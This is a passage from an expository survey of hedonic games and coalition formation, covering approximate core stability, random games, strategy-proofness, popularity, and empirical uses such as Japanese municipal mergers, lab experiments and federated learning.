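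The pairing method gives such a partition. For any two agents, at least one values its partner at least as much as it values the other agent. In a coalition of m agents, let i be the member who values its partner most, and let p be that value, with p = 0 if i is alone. Then i values each other member at no more than p, so its values for the rest of the coalition add up to at most (m − 1)p.

| Value of a group | What i has now | Most that i could get | Factor |
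|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | p | (m − 1)p | m − 1 |
| Sum divided by size | p/2 | (m − 1)p/m | 2(m − 1)/m, always below 2 |
| Sum divided by number of companions | p | p | 1 |

In the last row, the pairs are core-stable. With sums, no limit on the factor holds for all sizes, because a large group of people who like each other a little can be worth far more than one close friend.

Demeulemeester and Peters give an example with four agents. The pairs 12, 23, 34 and 14 are worth 3 to each member, the pair 13 is worth 2, and the pair 24 is worth 0. In the partition {12, 34}, everyone has one partner worth 3. If agents add up values, agents 1 to 4 would get 8, 6, 8 and 6 in a group of four, so everybody's value would at least double. If they divide the sum by the size of the group, agents 2 and 4 would get 6/4 = 3/2, the same as they have now, so the group of four does not block. Agents 1, 2 and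 3 would still leave together, but agents 1 and 3 would gain only 11%, from 3/2 to 5/3.

A small loss from moving can keep a partition together even when the core is empty. In the six-agent game with an empty core, the partition {12, 34, 56} gives everyone 7/2 when agents value groups by averages. Agents 1, 2 and 3 could form a group worth 4, 13/3 and 11/3 to them respectively, but agent 3 would gain less than 5%. The other two blocking coalitions, 345 and 156, also each contain an agent who would gain less than 5%. If every agent loses 5% of its current value by moving, no coalition can break away to the benefit of all its members.

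The two relaxations are linked. Fanelli and colleagues conjectured that in a symmetric fractional game, every q-size core-stable partition is also q/(q − 1)-improvement core-stable. Demeulemeester and Peters proved it, with a sharper bound for each size m of the breakaway group:

1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋ / m,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The table turns this into percentages. Each entry is an upper limit on the gain that a group of that size could give to all of its members.

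| No blocking coalition of up to | Group of 5 | Group of 6 | Group of 7 | Group of 8 | Any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 60% | 67% | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 agents | 20% | 33% | 29% | 38% | 50% |
| 4 agents | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 33% |

The largest possible gain does not always increase with group size. If no group of up to three agents blocks a partition, a group of six could still offer each member a gain of 33%, but a group of seven at most 29%. Demeulemeester and Peters found this pattern by having a computer search for games with the largest possible gains, and then proved the formula. The last two rows apply only to games that have such a partition, which the six-agent game does not.

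Stability against small groups also limits how inefficient a partition can be. In a symmetric fractional game, a q-size core-stable partition always has at least (q − 1)/(2q) of the highest possible total value, and no better guarantee is possible. For q = 2, the guarantee is a quarter.

All of these bounds require symmetric values. Without symmetry, two agents may not want to form a pair, even though all three agents would gain from forming a group with a third. Demeulemeester and Peters give a three-agent example in which no pair blocks but the gain from forming the whole group can be arbitrarily large.

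### Allowing a few coalitions to block

In 2023, Fioravanti and colleagues proposed counting blocking coalitions instead of limiting their size or gains. A partition is ε-fractionally core-stable if at most a share ε of all coalitions block it. Only one of the flatmates' seven possible coalitions, 23, blocks {12, 3}, so this partition meets the condition for ε = 1/7. In the six-agent game with averages, 3 of the 63 coalitions block {12, 34, 56}, a share of just under 5%.

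Fioravanti and colleagues give efficient algorithms for anonymous games and for fractional games in which every value is 0 or 1. The algorithms find partitions with a guaranteed upper limit on the share of coalitions that block, and this limit falls exponentially as the number of agents grows.

This is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all coalitions in a large population contain about half of it. Among 100 agents, coalitions with ten members or fewer make up about 1.5 in every 10¹⁷. All of these small coalitions could block a partition without noticeably changing the share of coalitions that block, and they are the ones that could organise most easily. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, note that the algorithms do not guarantee individual rationality, so a partition could pass even if some agents would rather be alone. The relaxation suits cases where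 breakaways arise from chance meetings better than cases where dissatisfied people look for each other.

### Random games

Examples without stable partitions often look contrived, and a computer had to find some of them. Bullinger and Kraiczy therefore ask whether a typical game has a stable partition. They study additively separable games in which each agent's value for each other agent is an independent random number, and they examine stability against moves by single agents as the number of agents grows.

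**Contractual Nash stability**, where agents need their group's permission to leave, is easy to achieve by putting everyone in one group. An agent can then leave only if nobody else values it positively. If positive and negative values are equally likely, the chance that nobody can leave is at least (1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ for n agents, which is 98% for ten agents and more than 99.99% for twenty.

If values are uniformly distributed and positive on average, the probability that a single group of all agents is Nash-stable approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, since each agent's many values almost certainly add up to more than 0. Bullinger and Kraiczy prove that when the average is exactly 0, as with values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the probability that any Nash-stable partition exists approaches 0.

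A rough count shows why this happens when all groups have the same size. Suppose there are m groups. An agent is content only if its own group has the highest total of all m and that total is not negative, which has a probability of about (1 − 1/2ᵐ)/m. There are at most about mⁿ/m! ways to divide n agents into m equal groups, so the expected number of Nash-stable partitions of this kind is at most about

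(1 − 1/2ᵐ)ⁿ / m!.

The first factor is tiny when there are few groups, because some agents would rather be alone than in any of them, and m! is huge when there are many. For 100 agents in five groups, the result is about 0.0003. The full proof must also handle groups of unequal size.

By contrast, Bullinger and Kraiczy give an efficient algorithm that, for the same random values, finds an **individually stable** partition with probability approaching 1. This partition is also contractually Nash-stable.

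1. Divide the agents into 20 sets of equal size. Within each set, form small groups whose members all value each other at ½ or more. The size of these groups is about one eighth of log₂ n.
2. Merge the small groups into larger ones, taking one from each of the 20 sets, in such a way that every member's total stays positive.
3. Add the few agents left over to groups that suit them.

The small groups make their members happy but are too small to keep others out, so they are merged into groups of about 2.5 log₂ n agents. A group of c agents accepts a newcomer only if every member values the newcomer at 0 or more, which happens with probability 1/2ᶜ. For the merged groups, this is about 1/n^2.5. There are fewer than n² pairs of an agent and a group it might join, so the expected number of pairs in which the group accepts the agent is below about 1/√n, which approaches 0 as n grows. With a million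 agents, the merged groups would have about 50 members.

Random roommates problems are less likely to have a stable matching as the number of people grows. With four people, no stable matching exists only when three of them rank the fourth last and the three's first choices form a circle. Any of the four can be the person ranked last. The other three all rank that person last with probability 1/27, and their first choices then form a circle with probability 1/4, so the probability that no stable matching exists is 4 × 1/27 × 1/4 = 1/27.

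For large n, the probability of a stable matching has a proven upper limit of about n^(−1/17), but the true probability is probably much lower. Mertens estimated from simulations in 2005 that it falls roughly like n^(−1/4), which would give about 39% for 1,000 people and 7% for a million. A marriage market always has a stable matching.

The two models differ mainly in what a breakaway requires. Two roommates need only each other's agreement to break away, and the number of such pairs grows with the square of the population. In Bullinger and Kraiczy's groups, any of dozens of members can reject a newcomer. Their model also assumes that opinions are independent, but in real populations some people are popular with nearly everyone, and friends of friends often like each other.

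Bullinger and Kraiczy's results do not cover the core. A random game with groups of any size has many more partitions that might be stable than a roommates problem has, but also exponentially more coalitions that might block them. The random fractional games mentioned earlier all had a core-stable partition, but their values were symmetric, so they do not settle whether random games in general have one.

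## Do the other virtues of stable matchings survive?

Stable marriages always exist, and an algorithm can find one in a way that gives one side of the market no reason to lie about its preferences. If preferences are strict, the stable matchings also have an orderly structure, and none of them would lose a vote against another matching. Most of these properties fail when groups may have any size, although friend-oriented games keep some of them.

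### Who gains by lying?

A rule chooses a partition based on the preferences that all agents report. It is **strategy-proof** if no agent can get a coalition it likes better by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report.

Roth proved in 1982 that no rule that always chooses a stable marriage is strategy-proof. The earlier market with men A, B and C and women X, Y and Z shows why. Its two stable matchings both pair A with Y. B and C prefer the one with BZ and CX, while X and Z prefer the one with BX and CZ.

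- If the rule chooses AY, BZ, CX, then X can report that she would rather be single than marry anyone but B. That leaves AY, BX, CZ as the only stable matching, and X gets B instead of C.
- If the rule chooses AY, BX, CZ, then B can report that he would marry only Y or Z. That leaves AY, BZ, CX as the only stable matching, and B gets Z instead of X.

When the men propose in Gale and Shapley's algorithm, which economists call deferred acceptance, no man can gain by lying. Dubins and Freedman proved in 1981 that no group of men can all gain by lying together. Women can still gain by lying, as X does.

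### Sönmez's theorem

Giving up stability and requiring only Pareto-optimal and individually rational partitions does not help make a rule strategy-proof. Sönmez (1999), in *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, showed that if a strategy-proof rule always chooses such partitions, then in every game each agent is indifferent between all partitions in the strict core, and the rule chooses one of them whenever the strict core is nonempty.

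The theorem assumes that agents can shorten their lists, meaning that for any coalition an agent likes, it can report that being alone comes right after that coalition. With strict preferences, the conclusion is that no game may have two core-stable partitions. Three agents are enough to violate this:

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 123 | 23 | 2 |
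| 3 | 23 | 123 | 13 | 3 |

This is the earlier weak top-coalition example, in which {123} and {12, 3} are both core-stable. Sönmez's proof shows that a rule with all three properties would have to choose both.

The rule must choose {12, 3} when all three agents report truthfully. Suppose first that agent 1 reports that it accepts only 123 and 12, agent 2 reports that it accepts only 12, and agent 3 tells the truth. The only individually rational partitions are then {12, 3} and everyone alone. Agents 1 and 2 prefer {12, 3} and agent 3 is alone either way, so the rule must choose {12, 3}. Now let agent 1 report truthfully. It could still get 12 by shortening its list, so the rule must give it 12 or 123, and agent 2's report excludes 123. Finally, let agent 2 report truthfully too. It could get its favourite, 12, by lying, so the rule must still give it 12.

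**Why the rule must choose {123}.** If each agent shortens its list to end at 123, one member of every pair refuses that pair, so the rule must choose {123}. When agent 1 reports its true list again, it keeps 123, its favourite. When agent 2 does the same, the rule must give it 123 or 12. It cannot give agent 2 the pair 12, because then an agent whose true list was the short one would gain by reporting the long one. Agent 2 therefore stays in 123, and the same reasoning applies to agent 3.

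Both arguments end with all three agents telling the truth, so the rule would have to choose two different partitions for the same game. The general proof shortens lists in the same way, and it also applies to marriage markets with at least two men and two women and to roommates problems with at least four people. *Strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores revisited* (Ehlers, 2018) extends the theorem to agents who also care about what others receive.

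Takamiya (2003) proved a converse in *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores*. If agents can report a wide enough range of preferences and every agent is always indifferent among the partitions in the core, every rule that chooses from the core is strategy-proof. Pápai's single-lapping families have exactly one stable partition for any strict preferences, so they have a strategy-proof rule. There may be few other strategy-proof rules for additively separable preferences. According to *Strategy-Proof Coalition Formation* (Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2005), single-lapping rules are the only ones that are also individually rational and meet some further conditions.

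### When agents cannot shorten their lists

Top-responsive preferences get around the theorem. Under them, an agent judges a group mainly by its favourite companions there. Alcalde and Revilla (2003), in *Researching with Whom*, proved that their Top Covering Algorithm is strategy-proof, and that no other rule for these preferences is both core-stable and strategy-proof. This is surprising, because such games can have several core-stable partitions. One of their examples uses best-member preferences:

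| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 123 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 23 | 123 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 123 | 23 | 3 |

Both {123} and {23, 1} are core-stable, and the algorithm chooses {123}. If a rule chose {23, 1} instead, agent 3 could gain by falsely reporting that it would rather be alone than with only agent 2. That would leave {123} as the only core-stable partition, and agent 3 prefers it.

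Only agent 2 prefers {23, 1} to {123}. It would like to report that it accepts 23 but not 123, because {23, 1} would then be the only stable partition. But this report is not top responsive. An agent that prefers 23 to being alone must also prefer 123 to being alone, because 123 contains the same favourite companion. The rule is therefore safe from such misreports only where agents really have top responsive preferences, or where they report only their preferences over companions and the rule derives the ranking of groups from those.

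Friend-oriented games also have a strategy-proof rule. Klaus, Klijn and Özbilen (2023), in *Core Stability and Strategy-Proofness in Hedonic Coalition Formation Problems with Friend-Oriented Preferences*, study a broader version of these games, in which agents may like some friends more than others. Adding an enemy always makes a group worse for an agent, and adding a friend always makes it better, even if enemies come too. They prove that choosing the strongly connected components of the friendship network is the only core-stable and strategy-proof rule, and that under this rule no group of agents can gain by lying together.

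A single agent i cannot gain by lying. Its group consists of everyone who can reach i by following friendship arrows and whom i can also reach. The arrows that i reports do not affect who can reach i. If i tells the truth, its group contains all of its friends who can reach it, and no lie can bring in the others. Each friend in the group also brings in everyone whom that friend can reach and who can reach i, so i cannot remove an enemy from the group without losing a friend.

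This result is slightly weaker if agents can be neutral towards others. The rule is still core-stable, and no group can lie so that all its members gain. But Klaus and colleagues prove that no core-stable rule can prevent groups from lying so that some members gain and none lose.

### What a truthful rule costs

Choosing the components can leave agents with far less total value than they could have. Suppose a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −1/n. In *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Friends and Enemies Games*, Flammini, Kodric and Varricchio (2020) describe a network in which n − 1 agents all have the remaining agent as their only friend, and that agent has no friends. Each agent is then a component alone, so the total value is 0.

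A group of the celebrity and k others contains k friendships and k² unfriendly opinions, so its total value is k − k²/n. The maximum is about n/4, when about half of the others join. With 100 agents, the best group is the celebrity and 50 others, with a total value of 25. Stability causes this particular loss, because the celebrity would leave any group.

However, a rule that gives up stability and maximises total value is not strategy-proof. Flammini and colleagues propose truthful rules that first divide the agents into parts without looking at their reports, then group all agents within each part who are connected by friendships, regardless of direction. An honest agent is then grouped with all of its friends in its part, and it cannot avoid enemies by lying without losing friends.

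Their deterministic rule achieves at least 1/n of the maximum total value. Dividing the agents into two groups at random does much better, achieving at least a quarter of the maximum on average. In the example with 100 agents, assigning each agent by coin toss gives an average total of 24.75 out of 25, but it puts the celebrity in a group with about 50 people the celebrity would rather avoid.

Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025) weaken the truthfulness requirement instead of using randomness. Their rules only have to prevent obviously profitable lies, where either the best or the worst possible result of lying is better than the corresponding result of telling the truth. A rule can meet this requirement and still choose the partition with the highest total value. That partition is NP-hard to find, but a deterministic polynomial-time rule gets within a factor of about 4 of its value.

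Enemy-oriented games are harder. The polynomial-time truthful rule for them loses a factor of up to (1 + √2)n, and doing substantially better is NP-hard even without requiring truthfulness. If running time does not matter, a truthful rule can get within a factor of 1 + √2, about 2.4, according to the journal version of the 2020 paper, *Strategyproof mechanisms for Friends and Enemies Games* (Flammini and Varricchio, 2022).

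### The lattice of stable matchings

In a marriage market with strict preferences, if every man chooses the better of his two wives from any two stable matchings, no two men choose the same woman. The resulting matching is stable, and every woman gets the worse of her two husbands. The stable matchings therefore form what mathematicians call a lattice. Among them, one is best for all the men and one is best for all the women.

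Hedonic games have no men and women, but one could still ask whether the agents can be divided into two sides that behave in this way. Four agents are enough to show that this can be impossible. In this game, every coalition not listed is worse than being alone:

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1234 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 1234 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 1234 | 34 | 3 |
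| 4 | 1234 | 34 | 24 | 4 |

If only pairs could form, this would be a marriage market with agents 1 and 4 on one side. The matching {12, 34} would be best for them, and {13, 24} would be best for agents 2 and 3. When all four may also form one group, {1234} is core-stable too, and agent 4 likes it best. Agent 1 still prefers {12, 34}, and agents 2 and 3 still prefer {13, 24}. Because there are now three different favourites, any division of the agents into two sides puts agents who disagree about the best stable partition on the same side.

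A friend-oriented game from Woeginger's survey is closer to marriage. Agents A₁ and A₂ are mutual friends, and so are B₁ and B₂. In addition, A₁ regards B₁ as a friend and B₂ regards A₂ as one. The arrows from A₁ to B₁, B₂, A₂ and back to A₁ form a cycle, so the components rule puts all four together. The two pairs are also core-stable:

| Agent | In the pair | In the group of four |
|---|---|---|
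| A₁ and B₂ | 1 friend, no enemies | 2 friends, 1 enemy |
| A₂ and B₁ | 1 friend, no enemies | 1 friend, 2 enemies |

A₁ and B₂ prefer the group of four, while A₂ and B₁ prefer the pairs, so in each pair one agent gains from the change and the other loses, as in the marriage problem. But the two partitions have different numbers of groups. Klaus and colleagues found that in all friend-oriented games, every core-stable partition either consists of the components or splits some of them into smaller groups.

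### Who stays single?

In a marriage market with strict preferences, the same people are single in every stable matching. Let M be any stable matching, and let M* be the stable matching that is best for the men. Every man married in M is also married in M*, since he does at least as well there. Every woman married in M* is also married in M, since M* is the worst stable matching for her. Each matching has as many married men as married women, so M and M* have the same number of couples, and the same people are married in both.

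This means that the choice of stable matching does not affect who is left single. The same is true of roommates with strict preferences, because Tan's arrangements for a given problem all have the same odd cycles, and a person alone is an odd cycle of length one.

In a hedonic game, whether an agent ends up alone can depend on which stable partition forms. An example from Klaus and colleagues shows this with three agents who have friend-oriented preferences. Agent 1's only friend is 2, agent 2's friends are 1 and 3, and agent 3's only friend is 1. Both {123} and {12, 3} are core-stable, but agent 3 is alone only in the second. The trio does not block {12, 3} because agent 1 is already with its only friend and does not want to be with agent 3, an enemy.

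### Winning a vote

Gärdenfors proposed in 1975 to test a matching by a vote. A partition is **popular** if no other partition would beat it in a vote where each agent chooses the one they prefer and indifferent agents abstain. Every popular partition is Pareto optimal, because a change that helps somebody and harms nobody would win the vote.

Gärdenfors proved that every stable marriage is popular if preferences are strict. Suppose people vote between a stable matching M and an alternative. In every new couple that the alternative creates, at least one partner votes for M, since otherwise the couple would block M. Each new couple therefore gives M at least as many votes as the alternative. People who are single in the alternative either were single in M too or vote for M, so the alternative cannot win. The proof doesn't depend on having two sides, so stable matchings of roommates with strict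 preferences are popular too.

It does rely on groups having two members. One objector is also enough to stop a new group of five from blocking, but the other four can outvote that objector. In the example with agents 1, 2 and 3 above, {12, 3} is core-stable but loses to {123} by two votes to one.

Sometimes no core-stable partition is popular. In the earlier example of ten agents in a circle, each of whom regards only the next one as a friend, the components partition puts everyone together, so each agent has one friend and eight enemies in the group. Klaus and colleagues prove that when the arrows form a single cycle like this, no other partition is core-stable. If agent 10 is moved into a group alone, agents 1 to 8 keep their friends and have one fewer enemy. Only agents 9 and 10 are worse off, so the stable partition loses by eight votes to two.

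A popular partition may not exist. Among the flatmates, {23, 1} beats {12, 3}, {13, 2} beats {23, 1}, and {12, 3} beats {13, 2}, each by two votes to one. This is the majority cycle that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The other two partitions lose to all three of these.

Ties can have the same effect even in marriage. *Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Gilboa, 2024) uses a game with three "top" agents and two "bottom" agents, b₁ and b₂. Every top agent values b₁ at 1 and b₂ at 2, b₁ values every top agent at 1, and b₂ values every top agent at 2. All other values are very negative. This is a marriage market in which the bottom agents do not care which top agent they marry, so any matching with two couples is core-stable. But the top agent left alone can take b₁ while b₁'s partner moves to b₂. Two top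 agents gain and one loses, so every such matching loses a vote to another matching.

Even in marriage markets, popularity is a weaker condition than stability. Suppose Carl would marry only Dora, Dora prefers Ed to Carl, Ed prefers Dora to Fay, and Fay would marry only Ed. The only stable matching pairs Dora with Ed and leaves Carl and Fay single. If Carl marries Dora and Ed marries Fay instead, nobody is single. Carl and Fay gain and Dora and Ed lose, so a vote between the two matchings is tied. Both matchings are popular, although the second is unstable.

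### How hard is it to find a popular partition?

To check whether a partition is popular, one has to compare it with every other partition. For pairs, a computer can do this in polynomial time by searching for the alternative with the largest margin of votes, which is a standard matching problem. Brandt and Bullinger proved in 2022 that the check is coNP-complete for additively separable and fractional games. They also proved that deciding whether a popular partition exists is both NP-hard and coNP-hard in these games, which suggested that the problem was harder than either class. Bullinger and Gilboa then proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The table compares these results with those for pairs:

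| Setting | Does a popular partition exist? | Checking a given partition |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage, strict preferences | Always | Polynomial time |
| Marriage with ties, or roommates | Not always, NP-complete to decide | Polynomial time |
| Groups of at most three | Not always, NP-hard to decide | coNP-complete |
| Additively separable or fractional games | Not always, Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide | coNP-complete |

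In fractional games the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when no value is negative. Bullinger and Gilboa's proof for additively separable games replaces each of the three top agents in their example with a set of agents who together encode a logical formula. If no setting of the formula's variables has the required property, the game behaves like the original example and has no popular partition.

A partition is **strongly popular** if it beats every other partition, with no ties. A game can have at most one, because two strongly popular partitions would have to beat each other. Gilboa (2026), in *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, proves that deciding whether one exists is complete for the complexity class PCW, for both additively separable and fractional games. PCW is defined around the problem of deciding whether some candidate beats all others in pairwise votes when there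 may be exponentially many candidates.

PCW contains NP and coNP, but a randomised program with access to a solver for NP problems can decide any problem in PCW with a polynomial number of calls on average. Such a program would probably need exponentially many calls for ordinary popularity, as it would for the core of additively separable games. Requiring a clear winner therefore makes existence easier to decide, though fewer games have one.

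Additively separable games without negative values are much easier. Putting everyone in one group gives all agents their highest possible value, so this partition is always popular, and it is the only one that can be strongly popular. Gilboa proves that it is strongly popular exactly when the positive values connect all agents in a single network. If the network has two separate parts, splitting the group into those parts changes nobody's value, so the vote is tied. If the network is connected, every other partition separates some agent from somebody it values, and nobody gains. Excluding negative values does not make fractional games easier in this way, because agents may still prefer a smaller group.

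## What has the model been used for, and does it fit real groups?

The results so far take the agents' preferences as given. Someone designing groups has to decide what the members value and which moves they could make. To explain real groups, a researcher has to infer the preferences that could have produced them. The most detailed study of this kind concerns Japanese towns.

### Town mergers in Japan

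Between 1999 and 2010, the number of municipalities in Japan fell from 3,255 to 1,750. The national government encouraged mergers, but each municipality could choose which merger to join, if any. *Political mergers as coalition formation* (Weese, 2015) treats this as a hedonic game in which the agents are municipalities and a coalition is a merged municipality. Mergers did not cross the borders of Japan's 47 prefectures, so each prefecture is a separate game.

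Town m's payoff from joining a merger S is, apart from a constant,

β₀ log(1 − τ) + β₁ log(q − β₃) + β₂ℓₘ + ε,

where τ is the local tax rate, q is the quality of public services, β₃ is a minimum quality, and ℓₘ is the average distance from the town's residents to the place where the merged municipality provides its services. The last term, ε, stands for how well the members suit one another, which a researcher cannot observe. All members share the same τ, q and ε, so distance is the only thing they disagree about. Without it, all towns would rank coalitions in the same way, and a core-stable partition would exist.

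Grants from the national government shaped these payoffs. The smallest towns spent over ¥1,000,000 per resident a year on services that larger ones provided for slightly over ¥100,000, and grants covered the difference. A merged town would lose much of this money, and only 18 municipalities took part in mergers in the two decades before 1999. The government then cut grants, mostly to small towns. It promised that for ten years a merger would not reduce the towns' total grant, and it let merging towns issue heavily subsidised bonds.

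### Estimating preferences when several partitions are stable

Weese uses the three flatmates' preferences to show why the core of such a game may be empty. He therefore uses a weaker notion of stability, in which some members of a coalition can split off from it or whole coalitions can merge, but no other moves are allowed. {12, 3} is then stable, because agent 2 cannot leave agent 1 and join agent 3 in one step. The other two partitions with a pair are stable for the same reason. A merger counts only if no part of the new coalition would then break away, so mergers and splits cannot follow one another in a cycle, and a stable partition always exists.

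The flatmates have three stable partitions, and the theory does not determine which one will form. Weese's estimates do not depend on this choice. They use two conditions that the observed mergers must meet:

- In any part of a merged municipality, at least one town prefers the full merger to a merger of that part alone.
- Of any two towns that stayed single, at least one did not want to merge with the other.

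Weese then looks for β values that satisfy these conditions without extreme values of ε. The model must also not predict more mergers than took place before 1999 or in the big-city prefectures, which the new incentives hardly affected. In those prefectures 6% of municipalities merged, compared with about 65% in rural ones.

The unobserved term, ε, is a problem because there are so many possible coalitions. A prefecture with 100 towns has about 17 trillion possible groups of ten. If each had its own independent ε, the group that formed could easily have an ε seven standard deviations above the average. Weese instead calculates ε for every coalition from two random numbers per town, which describe how culturally alike its residents are. Mergers with nearly the same members then have similar values of ε.

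This makes the calculation possible, but the assumption cannot be tested with the data. Some values of ε would make any partition stable, so the study assumes that the mergers were stable rather than testing it. A statistical test of the whole model did not reject it at the 95% level.

According to the estimates, a resident would accept services one kilometre further away in return for about ¥3,500 a year. Larger towns do provide services more cheaply, but the savings are only about half as large as the government's grant formula implied. Weese uses these figures to calculate how many municipalities would have been best for the country:

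| Situation | Municipalities |
|---|---|
| Before the mergers | 3,255 |
| After the mergers | 1,750 |
| The government's target | 1,000 |
| Best number if people were spread evenly over the country | 635 |
| Best pattern on the real map, if the government had imposed it | 796 to 1,097 |

The range in the last row depends on how much weight the government gives to residents of different towns. Leaving ε aside, the voluntary mergers produced 43–47% of the gains that imposed ones would have produced. Some merged oddly, such as six adjoining municipalities in Aomori prefecture that formed three pairs, none of them geographically connected. But the towns knew their own ε and the government did not. Weese very roughly estimates that, with ε included, the voluntary mergers did about as well as imposed ones would have.

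Weak incentives can explain why so few towns merged. On average, the new policy offset about 53% of the grant money that towns would have lost by merging under the old rules, while the best policy for a typical pair of identical towns would have offset about 91%. In simulations with pairs of neighbouring towns, 22–52% merged under incentives as strong as the actual ones, and 66–83% merged under the best ones.

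### School districts in Iowa

In *A spatial merger estimator with an application to school district consolidation* (2009), Gordon and Knight study a wave of school district mergers in Iowa in the 1990s. Their method takes into account that both districts have to agree, that each has several possible partners, and that one merger affects which others are possible.

As Weese explains, their model lets districts merge only in pairs, and both members of a pair value the merger equally. All districts then rank the possible pairs the same way, so only one matching is stable if no two pairs have the same value. Such a model could not describe the Japanese mergers, some of which involved as many as 15 municipalities that disagreed about distance.

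### Mutual first choices

Other researchers start from data about what people think of one another. In *Matching soulmates* (2021), Leo, Lou and colleagues call a top coalition, one that all its members like best, "soulmates". They apply the earlier procedure of forming top coalitions one after another to games where it may stop before everyone has a group. Every core-stable partition of such a game, if any exist, contains all the coalitions that the procedure forms.

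Leo and colleagues applied the hedonic games model to three data sets, allowing only pairs. None of the data sets contains rankings of partners, so they inferred preferences from other information and broke ties at random, repeating the tie-breaking 1,000 times.

| People | Evidence of preference | Average share paired | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 university students | Length of private messages sent on a social network | 39.0% | 39.4% |
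| 44 consultants at one firm | Ratings of colleagues' expertise | 31.3% | 77.3% |
| 551 speed-daters | Overall liking | 26.2% | 36.6% |
| The same speed-daters | Shared interests | 31.0% | 43.2% |

These shares are far higher than chance would produce. If 1,350 people ranked one another at random, on average only about one of them would be the first choice of their first choice. Among the students, the first round alone paired 234 people. Students who receive long messages tend to send long replies, which makes first choices more likely to be mutual. The figures for consultants are less informative because the consultants rated colleagues on only a five-point scale, and the result depends heavily on how ties are broken.

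The procedure can also assign people to groups, and it gives those it matches little reason to lie. Nobody it matches on the basis of a truthful report can be among several people who would all gain by changing their reports together. The 60–75% of people left over have no such guarantee, and they may have no stable matching at all.

### Groups in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the preferences themselves and see which groups form. Robbett (2015), in *Voting with hands and feet*, placed 120 students in populations of eight. In each of twenty rounds, everyone chose one of seven locations, and those who chose the same location formed a group with a common policy p between 0 and 1. A member with ideal policy a earned

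group size − 60 × (a − p)².

Each population had two people with each of the ideals 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85. If people with the same ideal pair up and adopt it as their policy, everyone earns 2. This partition is Nash-stable, since someone who moves to the nearest other pair earns at most 3 − 60 × 0.2² = 0.6. But if the two lower types form one group with policy 0.25 and the two higher types form another with policy 0.75, everyone earns 4 − 60 × 0.1² = 3.4. No set of people can gain by moving together from this second partition.

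Two groups of four and four pairs were both stable against single moves in every session, so stability alone could not predict the results, which depended on who set the policies. When each location had a fixed policy, no population reached the two groups of four, and nearly all split into four pairs. When the members of a group voted on its policy, most participants ended up in the two larger groups. Groups that voted could adjust their policy when newcomers arrived, whereas under fixed policies people had to move to a new location and hope that others would follow.

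A stable partition may also break down because people make mistakes. Molis and Veszteg (2010), in *Experimental results on the roommate problem*, found that participants generally made and accepted offers that improved their position, as the theory assumes. But isolated mistakes often upset matchings that should have been stable, especially in markets where people had incomplete information, and these mistakes did not disappear with experience.

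### Sharing data

In federated learning, hospitals with too few records to make good estimates on their own can train a statistical model together without handing over the records. Donahue and Kleinberg have modelled this as a hedonic game in which the agents are data owners, and each wants the shared model to have a small expected error on its own population.

A simple case shows what is at stake. Suppose each hospital has n records and wants to estimate an average for its own patients. Records within a hospital have variance v, and the true averages of different hospitals have variance σ². If m hospitals use the mean of all their records, each has an expected squared error of

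σ² + (v/n − σ²)/m.

Let v = 100 and σ² = 4. If each hospital has ten records, its error is 10 alone, 5.2 in a group of five and 4.6 in a group of ten, so one group of all hospitals is core-stable. If each has fifty records, its error is 2 alone and 3 in a pair, so the core-stable partition leaves every hospital alone. When hospitals have different numbers of records, members of the same group have different errors and may disagree about whom to include.

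### Clusters that no point wants to leave

Clustering means sorting data points into groups of similar points. If each point is an agent that wants to be close to the rest of its group, a partition is stable when no point would rather be in another cluster. *Stability and Segregation in Group Formation* (Milchtaich and Winter, 2001) studies this model where the agents are people who prefer others like themselves. Each person wants to minimize their average distance to the other members of their group. The number of groups is fixed, because otherwise everyone could reduce this distance to zero by being alone.

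A stable partition may not exist even for five points in a plane and two groups. In their example, points 1 to 5 are at (0, 0), (0, 47), (55, 62), (101, 55) and (74, −34). Starting from the most natural clusters, the points keep moving:

| Clusters | Next move | Mover's average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 345 | 3 joins 12 | 72.2 to 69.9 |
| 123 and 45 | 4 joins 123 | 93.0 to 87.6 |
| 1234 and 5 | 1 joins 5 | 81.6 to 81.4 |
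| 234 and 15 | 2 joins 15 | 79.2 to 78.4 |
| 34 and 125 | 5 joins 34 | 95.6 to 95.4 |

The last move restores the first partition, and the other ten ways to form two clusters are unstable too.

If the points lie on a line, a stable partition always exists. For two groups, one can find such a partition by starting with any division into a left and a right group. If the point nearest the boundary would be better off in the other group, the boundary moves past it. This process ends after finitely many steps.

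A clustering can be stable even when another would be better for every point. Suppose the points 0, 5, 5, 5 form one group and 4, 4, 4, 9 the other. No point can reduce its average distance to the others in its group by switching groups. The point 0, for example, has an average distance of 5 now and would have 5.25 in the other group. Yet with the groups 0, 4, 4, 4 and 5, 5, 5, 9, the average distance would fall from 5 to 4 for the points 0 and 9, and from 5/3 to 4/3 for all the others.

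Milchtaich and Winter show that this problem disappears if each agent instead prefers to be close to the average position of its group. On a line, every stable partition divides the agents into consecutive stretches, and no other partition with the same number of groups is better for everyone. If agents move one at a time in a random order, they reach such a partition with probability 1. The rule resembles k-means, a common clustering method that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average.

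### Payments and effects between groups

The main objections to hedonic games as a description of real groups are that members can often pay one another and that groups affect outsiders. Weese argues that the first does not apply to mergers of Japanese towns, because a town could not win over a reluctant partner by promising it low taxes or a nearby city hall. The merged municipality would make those decisions later, and the old towns would no longer exist to enforce the promise. The national government's grants are compatible with the model because the government announced the rules in advance.

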